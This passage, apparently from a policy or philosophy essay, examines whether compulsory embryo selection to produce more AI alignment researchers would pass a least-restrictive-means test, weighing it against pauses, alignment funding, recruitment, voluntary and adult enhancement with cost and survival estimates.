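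In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian children for their high IQs. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom he tested and left out because they scored too low, both won the physics prize. Laureates are so rare that a group of 1,500 would probably contain none even if IQ mattered a great deal. The two omissions are more informative, since they suggest that a programme selecting only for test scores, whether among recruits or embryos, would miss some of the people it most needs.

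The history of science can't settle the question either. Everyone who has ever solved a hard problem was within the natural range of ability, because nobody outside it has existed. Their successes show that people in this range can do extraordinary things when they have enough time and earlier work to build on, but not that they can do everything.

Benson-Tilsen wants large numbers of enhanced people partly because he expects wisdom, philosophical insight, persistence and curiosity to be harder to raise than intelligence. He hopes that enough of those people will have these qualities by chance. The same hope applies to people already alive. If one in a thousand people at least three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence has the right mixture of other qualities, there are about 11,000 of them in the world, ten times the number now working in the field. Most of the technical organisations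 that MATS interviewed also expect that within two years they will value this sort of person more, because they will need researchers who can create new approaches as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

Opponents of compulsion need to show only that recruitment could save as much time as compulsion would, not that recruits could fully replace strongly enhanced people. In the earlier example, a voluntary enhancement programme led to a solution in year 41, and compulsion moved it to year 40. A recruitment drive that took effect in year 5 would match this if it sped up the work by about 3%, so that the remaining 36 years of work took 35. Tripling the field would surely do that if researchers in the present range of ability can contribute to the solution at all. If the solution requires abilities that only enhancement can produce, recruits might still solve easier problems first,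 but this might not bring the solution forward at all.

### What an extra researcher costs

To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose each enhanced birth costs $30,000 for IVF, testing and administration. Each new researcher would cost $30 million if one in every 1,000 of these children later joined the field, or $300,000 if one in ten did. In both cases the state would pay decades before the work began.

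Even one AI safety researcher per 1,000 births is optimistic, since the field now employs about one person in seven million. If every child gained 3 IQ points, more than a third of those above 145 would still have to choose AI safety to reach that rate. One in ten is imaginable only if the children were strongly enhanced or had parents who were already devoted to the cause.

Training an existing person is cheaper. Kidd says each additional MATS fellow costs $40,800. If 80% of fellows go on to work in the field, the cost is $51,000 for each one who does. If, pessimistically, three-quarters of those would have entered the field without MATS, each researcher the programme added would cost about $204,000.

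The researcher also needs a salary. Ten years' pay at $350,000 a year, the middle of METR's range, comes to $3.5 million, not counting computing power. An enhanced researcher would also have to be paid, so the fair comparison leaves salaries out and is between $204,000 and either $300,000 or $30 million. With $30 million, the state could train eight additional people today and employ them all for ten years.

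The gap between $204,000 and $300,000 is small enough to ignore, but timing matters because a trained adult can start within months, while children born now would take about 25 years. At a real return of 3% a year, the $300,000 spent on births would grow to about $630,000 over that time if invested instead. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% a year, humanity has only a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without one.

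The example understates the case for enhancement in two ways. Parents want healthy and clever children for their own reasons, so the whole cost of each birth should not count as AI safety spending. And if one strongly enhanced researcher could do what no number of ordinary researchers can, $30 million would be a bargain. Either way, a state that can afford universal embryo selection cannot plausibly claim that recruitment is too expensive.

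### Enhancing adults who agree to it

If alignment does need people beyond the present range of human ability, the state could try to enhance adult volunteers. Unlike an embryo, a volunteer can read about the risks, ask questions and refuse. Most methods of enhancing adults would also leave their descendants unchanged, and the state would not have to interfere with anyone's decision to have children.

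Adults' consent would need protection. A laboratory that promoted only researchers with brain implants would put heavy pressure on the others to get them, and a volunteer who regretted an operation might not be able to reverse it. Medical regulators already deal with these problems in drug trials and experimental surgery. With similar safeguards, voluntary adult enhancement would burden rights far less than compelled embryo selection.

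No known method of enhancing adults works well enough. Stimulant drugs can keep a tired person alert, but they do little for a rested person's ability to solve hard problems, and there is no evidence that a pill could add 30 IQ points. Brain–computer interfaces, which connect electrodes in or near the brain to a computer, have let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but nobody has shown that they make a healthy person more intelligent. Gene therapy would have to alter a very large number of brain cells. Denecke and Korpan, who proposed it for adults in 2023, have since concentrated on embryos.

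Benson-Tilsen expects adult enhancement to take decades without a very large programme, mainly because of a lack of data. Geneticists can learn which variants go with higher intelligence by studying people who already exist, but a researcher who tries a new brain treatment on a volunteer may wait a year for a single result. That result may mislead, because people get better at IQ tests with practice. A treatment that worked might also take years to show its full effect, as the volunteer learned to think in new ways. Animal tests are useful for checking safety but cannot show whether a treatment would help someone with mathematics or philosophy.

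The adult brain is also difficult to change. It has lost many of the connections and much of the flexibility of a child's brain, and the processes that help a developing brain adjust to a genetic difference have largely finished. The skull, the immune system and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver drugs, cells or electrodes on a large scale. Benson-Tilsen thinks each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes might take several years of research, and strong enhancement might need several such increases.

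Work of this kind is slow because each experiment depends on the one before. A method that needed ten rounds of three years each would take 30 years, however much was spent on it. More funding could support several methods at once, which would raise the chance that one of them needed fewer rounds. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably leave reprogenetics to join a project on adult enhancement if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

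A government considering compulsory enhancement could afford such a project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Scoring embryos for every child born in the United States, at Nucleus's price, would cost about that much in a year and a half.

Adult enhancement could take longer to develop than embryo editing and still produce researchers as soon, because enhanced adults don't have to grow up first. Strongly enhanced children are unlikely to begin research before about 2051, so an adult method that took 25 years to develop would produce researchers at about the same time, and they might already have spent years on alignment. Benson-Tilsen's more serious doubt is whether any adult method would work, since he sees a clear technical route to strong enhancement through embryos but not through adults.

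For that reason, adult enhancement is not yet an alternative that would reduce AI risk in a real and substantial manner, and a court should not treat it as one. But if a state defended compulsory enhancement by saying that only human minds more capable than any today could save humanity, it would have to explain why it had not first funded a serious attempt to create such minds by enhancing volunteers.

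## Whether the alternatives replace enhancement or work beside it

The table compares reproductive enhancement with the alternatives. Effects in percentage points come from the earlier timing model, with a hazard rate of 5% a year and a solution in year 50. The rights ratings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Available in December 2026? | Earliest effect | Likely effect on AI risk | Rights burden |
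|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by one company | Yes, if the company chooses to | Immediate | Very small | Minor |
| Reporting rules, export controls and location checks | Partly in force | Immediate | Small on their own | Minor to moderate |
| Halt of a few years on the largest training runs | Needs laws and probably a treaty | On adoption | About 0.4 points a year with full compliance, more if alignment improves meanwhile | Minor to moderate |
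| Long global halt with a ban on research | Proposal only | On adoption | 5.2 points for ten hazard-free years | Serious |
| More funding for alignment research | Yes | Months to years | Nobody has measured it | Almost none |
| Recruiting able people | Yes | Months for trained people, years to triple the field | Nobody has measured it | Almost none |
| Enhancing consenting adults | No method works yet | Probably decades | Unknown | Minor, if consent is free |
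| Voluntary reproductive enhancement with subsidies | Selection for a few IQ points, but no strong enhancement | About 2051 for strongly enhanced researchers | 4.5 points if it brings the solution forward nine years | None to moderate |
| Compulsory reproductive enhancement | Needs new laws and the same missing technology | About 2051 | 0.6 points more if it brings the solution forward another year | Serious |

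Every figure in the fourth column depends on untested assumptions. The measures differ most in timing, since all the alternatives except adult enhancement could take effect decades before strongly enhanced researchers began work. A halt gives researchers more time, while funding, recruitment and enhancement make them better able to use it.

The last column depends on what makes a measure restrictive. *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means* contrasts counting the choices a measure removes with asking how valuable those choices are. By a simple count, a long halt on AI could look more restrictive than a selection law for IVF patients, because it would deny billions of people products they might have used. The ratings above give more weight to the value of the choice, and few choices matter more to people than whether and how to have a child.

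### Different jobs

The main objection to the necessity argument is that a state could halt AI training and run an enhancement programme at the same time. Allen and Selgelid make the general point by distinguishing a measure's overall goal from its subgoal, the particular result it should produce. In an epidemic, quarantine slows the spread of a disease and extra medicine reduces the harm to people who catch it. Both serve the overall goal of protecting public health, and a government that does both protects more people. Allen and Selgelid conclude that the least restrictive means test should rule out a measure only when a less burdensome one serves the same subgoal.

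On this view, a pause cannot make enhancement unnecessary, even if it lowers the risk by just as much. The next table uses the timing model to show how the benefit of an enhancement programme that would bring the solution forward from year 50 to year 40 depends on what else the world has done. As before, compulsion accounts for the last year of that acceleration.

| What the world has already done | Survival without enhancement | Survival with enhancement | Gain | Part due to compulsion |
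|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7% | 12.9% | 5.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Ten hazard-free years from a pause | 12.9% | 21.5% | 8.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Research that halves the chance that AGI is fatal | 53.8% | 56.4% | 2.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Recruitment that produces the solution in year 30 | 21.5% | 21.5% | 0 | 0 |

A pause complements enhancement by making it more valuable, because humanity is more likely to survive until the enhanced researchers finish their work. The third and fourth rows describe substitutes. Successful alignment research makes enhancement less valuable, and if recruits found the solution in year 30, enhanced researchers would have nothing to add.

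So the objection works against pauses and chip controls but not against funding and recruitment, which share enhancement's subgoal of solving the problem sooner. A state could not rule out those two alternatives by describing its subgoal as the birth of people more able than anyone alive, because that would treat the chosen means as the aim. It would have a better argument if it showed that only such people can solve alignment, but nobody has shown this.

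Allen and Selgelid would accept a second measure alongside the least burdensome one only if the two together produced more net benefit than that one alone. A state that had already adopted a pause would still have to show that the 1.1 points gained from compulsion outweighed the burden it placed on parents. One more hazard-free year would also add 1.1 points.

### Labels and lessons against a ban

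Opponents of compulsion may not need any single alternative to match it if they can combine several. The dispute over banning trans fats involved such a comparison. Trans fats are mostly artificial fats that manufacturers put in processed food to make it last longer, and they raise the risk of heart disease. In *Trans Fat Bans and Human Freedom* (2010), Resnik favoured combining education and labelling, and would allow a ban only where these were likely to be ineffective. Wilson and Dawson objected that people would die while governments waited to find out whether these measures worked.

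Later evidence mostly favours the ban. Hyseni, Bromley and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions*, found that labelling and individual dietary advice each cut consumption by about 0.8 grams a day, or 1.6 grams together if their effects add up. They give about 2.4 grams for rules that forced manufacturers or restaurants to change their recipes. The same number appears in a New York study they reviewed, which measured the fat in each fast-food purchase, so it may not be comparable with a daily total. Denmark offers a clearer example. Danes ate 4.5 grams a day in 1976. Earlier measures had cut that by two-thirds, to 1.5 grams, by 1995, and the ban that took effect in 2004 cut it to almost none.

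*Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality* (Kirk Allen, Pearson-Stuttard and colleagues, 2015) modelled trans fat policies for England and estimated that a total ban would prevent or postpone about 7,200 deaths from 2015 to 2020. Better labelling and a ban limited to restaurants and takeaways would each prevent or postpone between 1,800 and 3,500. Even if both partial measures reached the top of that range and their effects did not overlap, their combined total would be 7,000, slightly fewer than under the total ban. The total ban therefore passes on the strict reading of necessity. On the moderate reading, it might fail if the partial measures came that close, but their combined total could also be as low as 3,600.

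By these figures, if England relied on labelling alone while it gathered evidence, each year of delay would mean between 740 and 1,080 deaths that a ban would have prevented. Governments have often waited anyway. According to *Global Surveillance of trans-Fatty Acids*, mandatory labelling took effect in Canada in 2005 and in the United States in 2006, and both countries effectively banned trans fats only later. New York City first asked restaurants to remove them voluntarily, but few complied, so after a year the city made removal compulsory.

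The health effects of trans fat bans remained uncertain even after governments tried them. *Hospital Admissions for Myocardial Infarction and Stroke* (Brandt, Myerson and colleagues, 2017) found that admissions fell by an additional 6.2% in New York counties with restrictions, compared with counties without them. But *Impact of Austria's 2009 trans fatty acids regulation* found no fall in deaths that could be linked to Austria's rule, although the fats had largely disappeared from the foods tested. If researchers still disagree about a policy that about 40 countries have adopted in some form, a state should not expect precise evidence about compulsory enhancement.

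Small gains from several other ways of reducing AI risk could together match the gain from compulsory enhancement. Suppose a state already has the voluntary enhancement programme from the earlier example. A worldwide halt of six months would add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of survival. Alignment funding that lowered the chance of a fatal AGI by just under 0.4 points would add another 0.3. Together they would match the 0.6 points that compulsion would add. Their burdens also add up, but a six-month halt and a research budget are together far less burdensome than compelled IVF.

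Wilson and Dawson's objection to waiting has some force here, because 0.6 points is about 50 million expected deaths among people now alive. But if a state spent five years finding out how many parents would volunteer, it could lose at most the benefit that compulsion would have added.

### What a pause would be waiting for

Benson-Tilsen thinks a pause would gain time but eventually fail without a longer-term solution, since he doubts it could hold back theoretical research forever. He sees enhancement as that solution.

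He is right that a pause helps only if somebody eventually finds a solution. In the timing model, a ten-year halt raises the chance of survival only because somebody does. If nobody ever does, the danger returns when the halt ends, and a catastrophe becomes almost certain in the long run. This is a good reason to combine a pause with research, but it doesn't show that the research must depend on enhanced people.

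That conclusion depends on Benson-Tilsen's pessimism about today's researchers. In the forum discussion he started as TsviBT, he told a critic that he had spent about a decade on alignment, and that adding resources to it "basically doesn't help at the moment." He believes much of the alignment field agrees that the problem is extremely difficult and far from being solved in time. His experience deserves some weight, but he is judging the present rate of progress. A pause long enough for enhanced children to grow up would also give today's researchers and their students 25 years or more to work on the problem with the help of AI tools.

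A state that uses his argument faces a further difficulty. If AGI comes early, enhancement is nearly useless without a long pause, so the state's case is strongest when it assumes that the world will have one. The state cannot then tell a court that a pause is unavailable. If a pause of decades is possible, the state should adopt it first and see what researchers can do with the time. Without such a pause, the enhanced children may well arrive too late to help.

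### The third worker and the 3,000th

Benson-Tilsen also thinks the world puts too little into enhancement, because donors and researchers tend to choose the field they think matters most without checking how many others have chosen it. He thinks this holds even if most people are right to rank enhancement below AI safety. He asks whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to accelerate human intelligence amplification.

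To see how strong this argument can be, suppose the value of a field with n workers is k × ln(n), where k is the field's importance. The nth worker then adds about k/n, so the third worker on enhancement adds more than the 3,000th on AI safety unless AI safety is at least a thousand times as important. Nobody knows whether returns fall this fast, and his figure of 3,000 is well above the estimate of 1,100 full-time workers for 2025. Even so, a donor with one more salary to pay could reasonably spend it on enhancement research.

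High marginal value does not establish necessity, however, because the necessity test compares what whole measures achieve and how much they burden rights. Allen and Selgelid illustrate the difference with invented figures for an epidemic. An education campaign produces 10 units of benefit at a cost of 1, and a quarantine produces 20 at a cost of 10. The campaign produces five times as much benefit per unit of cost but only half the total benefit, so the strict test does not require the government to prefer it. By the same reasoning, enhancement does not become necessary just because the next worker it produces would add a large benefit relative to the cost.

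The advantage of being early also disappears as a programme grows. A state that hired 3,000 people to work on enhancement would be paying for a 3,000th worker there too. Benson-Tilsen wants biologists, geneticists and organisers who choose the job. His argument supports paying them to develop the technology, but it doesn't support compelling parents to use it.

Riccardo Zucco, the commenter who proposed attaching a moral upgrade to free enhancement, called enhancement a "secondary strategy" that deserves some money as a hedge against an uncertain future. This seems a fair reading of the portfolio argument. A government can hedge with research grants, much as investors do by holding a little of something that may turn out to be valuable.

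### Compulsory against voluntary enhancement

Even if Benson-Tilsen is right that enhancement adds something no pause, grant or recruitment drive can, a compulsory programme must still be justified against a voluntary one. Both have the same subgoal, more people of very high ability, and use the same clinics and technology, but the voluntary programme burdens parents much less. The test therefore applies even in Allen and Selgelid's narrow version, and the state has to explain what compulsion would add.

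The obvious answer is scale. Nobody has run either kind of programme for intelligence, so there is no evidence on how many parents would volunteer. Benson-Tilsen puts public support at very roughly 30% for raising intelligence and 45% for preventing disease. Support for a technology is a poor guide to how many people would use it, especially if using it requires hormone injections and surgery. But a subsidised programme could also offer protection against disease, which might attract parents who care little about IQ.

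With today's technology, making selection compulsory would add little to AI safety. Universal selection would give the United States about 4,000 extra people with IQs above 145 each year. If 30% of parents volunteered, the country would get about 1,200 of them without compulsion, so compulsion would add 2,800. If 1% of those 2,800 later chose AI safety, a far higher share than do now, the field would gain 28 people a year starting in the 2050s, whereas the training program MATS trains about 120 in a single round.

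If only 1% of American parents volunteered for strong enhancement, they would have 36,000 enhanced children a year, several times the number of people working in AI safety today. Compulsion would matter more if very few of those children had the other qualities the work requires. If one in a thousand had the right mixture of wisdom, persistence and curiosity, voluntary enhancement at 1% would produce 36 such people a year, and universal enhancement would produce 3,600. This is probably the best argument for enhancing children at scale. A state relying on it would need evidence that the qualities are that rare, that dozens of such people a year would be too few, and that better subsidies could not attract more parents.

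Compulsion would save little time. Benson-Tilsen thinks exceptional people might contribute after 15 to 20 years instead of 25, since the mathematician John von Neumann was doing important work at about 20, but this would help a voluntary programme as much as a compulsory one. In the early years, the number of births would probably depend on how many clinics and trained embryologists a country had, which it could increase with more funding but not by compelling parents. Compulsion might even delay the programme, because many people who would tolerate a voluntary technology would fight a compulsory one, and a new government might respond by banning both.

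Some of the benefits that Benson-Tilsen expects do not require large numbers of enhanced people. For example, he thinks a credible plan for strong enhancement would show people that they need not risk everything on AGI to get cures and prosperity, though he does not expect this effect to be very large. A voluntary programme would show this just as well as a compulsory one, and probably better, because people would be less hopeful about a technology that police had to enforce.

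A state might also defend compulsion on grounds of equality. Selgelid, in *Moderate eugenics and human enhancement*, warns that people's freedom to enhance their children may conflict with equality and may also reduce overall welfare. Universal enhancement might ease the conflict with equality, but that is a different aim from preventing an AI catastrophe, and an AI emergency would not justify measures taken to promote equality. Anomaly, in *Defending eugenics*, argues that defending eugenics does not commit anyone to state-sponsored coercion.

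### When a government could pause but will not

A government might concede that a pause would have been better but say it is now too late for one. Smith (2024) considers this kind of argument in public health in *Cause for coercion*, starting from Richard Coker's history of tuberculosis in New York. To save money, the city ignored rising infection rates and expert advice in the late 1980s, and many homeless and poor patients went without proper care. Officials later saw few other ways to control the epidemic, so they detained some patients who did not complete treatment.

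Smith thinks people should object to coercion that results from neglect, but he doesn't think the neglect automatically rules the coercion out. In his main example, a hospital has failed to arrange ventilation, vaccination or screening at the entrance, and a respiratory virus is already spreading. Only a ban on visitors would now protect the patients in time. If the hospital's failures made the ban impermissible, patients would suffer for the hospital's mistakes. Smith adds that a government may owe people more protection when its own conduct has put them in danger.

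The philosopher Daniel Schwartz describes a woman who destroys her only escape route and then has to shoot an attacker dead to save her life. She has no milder option when she shoots, but she had one earlier. Schwartz says that she breaches the requirement of necessity, though nobody can blame her for shooting when the alternative is death. Smith applies this reasoning to governments, arguing that they may breach necessity through earlier neglect and still be right to act, but that the public should hold them to account for the neglect.

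This argument gives little help to a government that could still pause AI development. The woman in the example can no longer escape, and the hospital can no longer install ventilation in time, but a government that refuses to halt training could still do so. Smith himself says that coercion is excessive when an equally effective measure without coercion is available.

The slow pace of enhancement further weakens the plea. Smith's argument is for emergencies in which milder measures would come too late, but compulsory enhancement would itself take at least 25 years to produce researchers. The programme could not prevent a catastrophe that came sooner. If the catastrophe were decades away, the government would have time to try a pause, funding and recruitment, so it is hard to find a date at which only enhancement would arrive in time.

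A government with less responsibility for the neglect would have a stronger case. Smith points out that a national health authority should not lose its powers because regional authorities failed. Likewise, a small country could not make the United States and China stop, and a government elected in 2040 might inherit a world in which dangerous models already ran on millions of private computers. Neither government would have chosen its position, but both could still offer parents voluntary enhancement, so they could not argue that other people's failures had left compulsory enhancement as the only form available.

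Schwartz argues that the mere passage of time does not turn one threat into another. This is a response to officials who might claim that each new generation of AI is a new threat and that courts should therefore ignore earlier refusals. An unexpected technical breakthrough might count as a new threat, but a more capable model from the same companies, using methods that officials had declined to regulate, would not.

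Smith argues that people who dislike visitor bans should be the strongest supporters of ventilation and vaccination, because those measures make the bans unnecessary. Anyone who opposes compulsory enhancement because a pause would be less restrictive has a similar reason to work for the pause, and their argument is much less credible if they oppose it.

### Grading the measures

Allen and Selgelid would prefer to rate measures on a scale rather than pass or fail them. Under a set of necessary conditions, a policy that fails one is impermissible, however well it meets the others. They compare this with a plant, which dies without water no matter how much sunlight it gets. On their scale, a measure would be more or less acceptable depending on how effective, proportionate, mild and publicly justified it was, and a strong result on one of these could make up for a weak result on another.

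Suppose, using invented figures, that compulsion has a 10% chance of delivering its 0.6 points, for an expected benefit of 0.06 points. A hazard-free year from a global halt would also add 0.6 points, but with only a 5% chance of getting one, the expected benefit is 0.03 points. On effectiveness alone, compulsion is better by 0.03 points, or about 2.5 million fewer expected deaths. Now add an alignment programme with a 5% chance of delivering another 0.6 points. Together, the halt and the programme have an expected benefit of about 0.06 points, which matches compulsion, and they are preferable because they burden rights much less.

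The order could easily change with other figures. If a global halt and better alignment research each had only a 1% chance of success, compulsion would keep a lead of nearly 0.05 percentage points, or about 4 million fewer expected deaths. The strict test would then rule out those alternatives, and judges would go on to final balancing. A graded scale would still give the alternatives some credit, but whoever did the grading would have to decide whether preventing 4 million expected deaths outweighed the forced treatment of millions of women, probably while knowing very little about any of the probabilities.

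Under grading, as under the moderate reading of necessity, opponents can no longer claim that compulsion is unjustified "however grave the danger". That makes grading risky, because a state can make almost any measure look worthwhile by multiplying a tiny and speculative probability by eight billion lives. Giving less weight to poorly supported estimates would reduce this risk. A legislature could also prohibit a few measures, such as forced abortion, whatever their score.

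Courts would find the scale harder to use than governments would. A judge has to uphold a law or strike it down, so someone must still choose the score a law needs to pass. Bilchitz worries that the strict necessity test leads judges to substitute their own view of the best measure for the legislature's, and grading would give them more room to do this. The scale suits a parliament or an advisory body that is choosing a combination of policies. It could fund voluntary enhancement research even if a pause scored higher, because the two can work together. It would credit compulsion only with enhancing people whom a well-funded voluntary programme had failed to attract.
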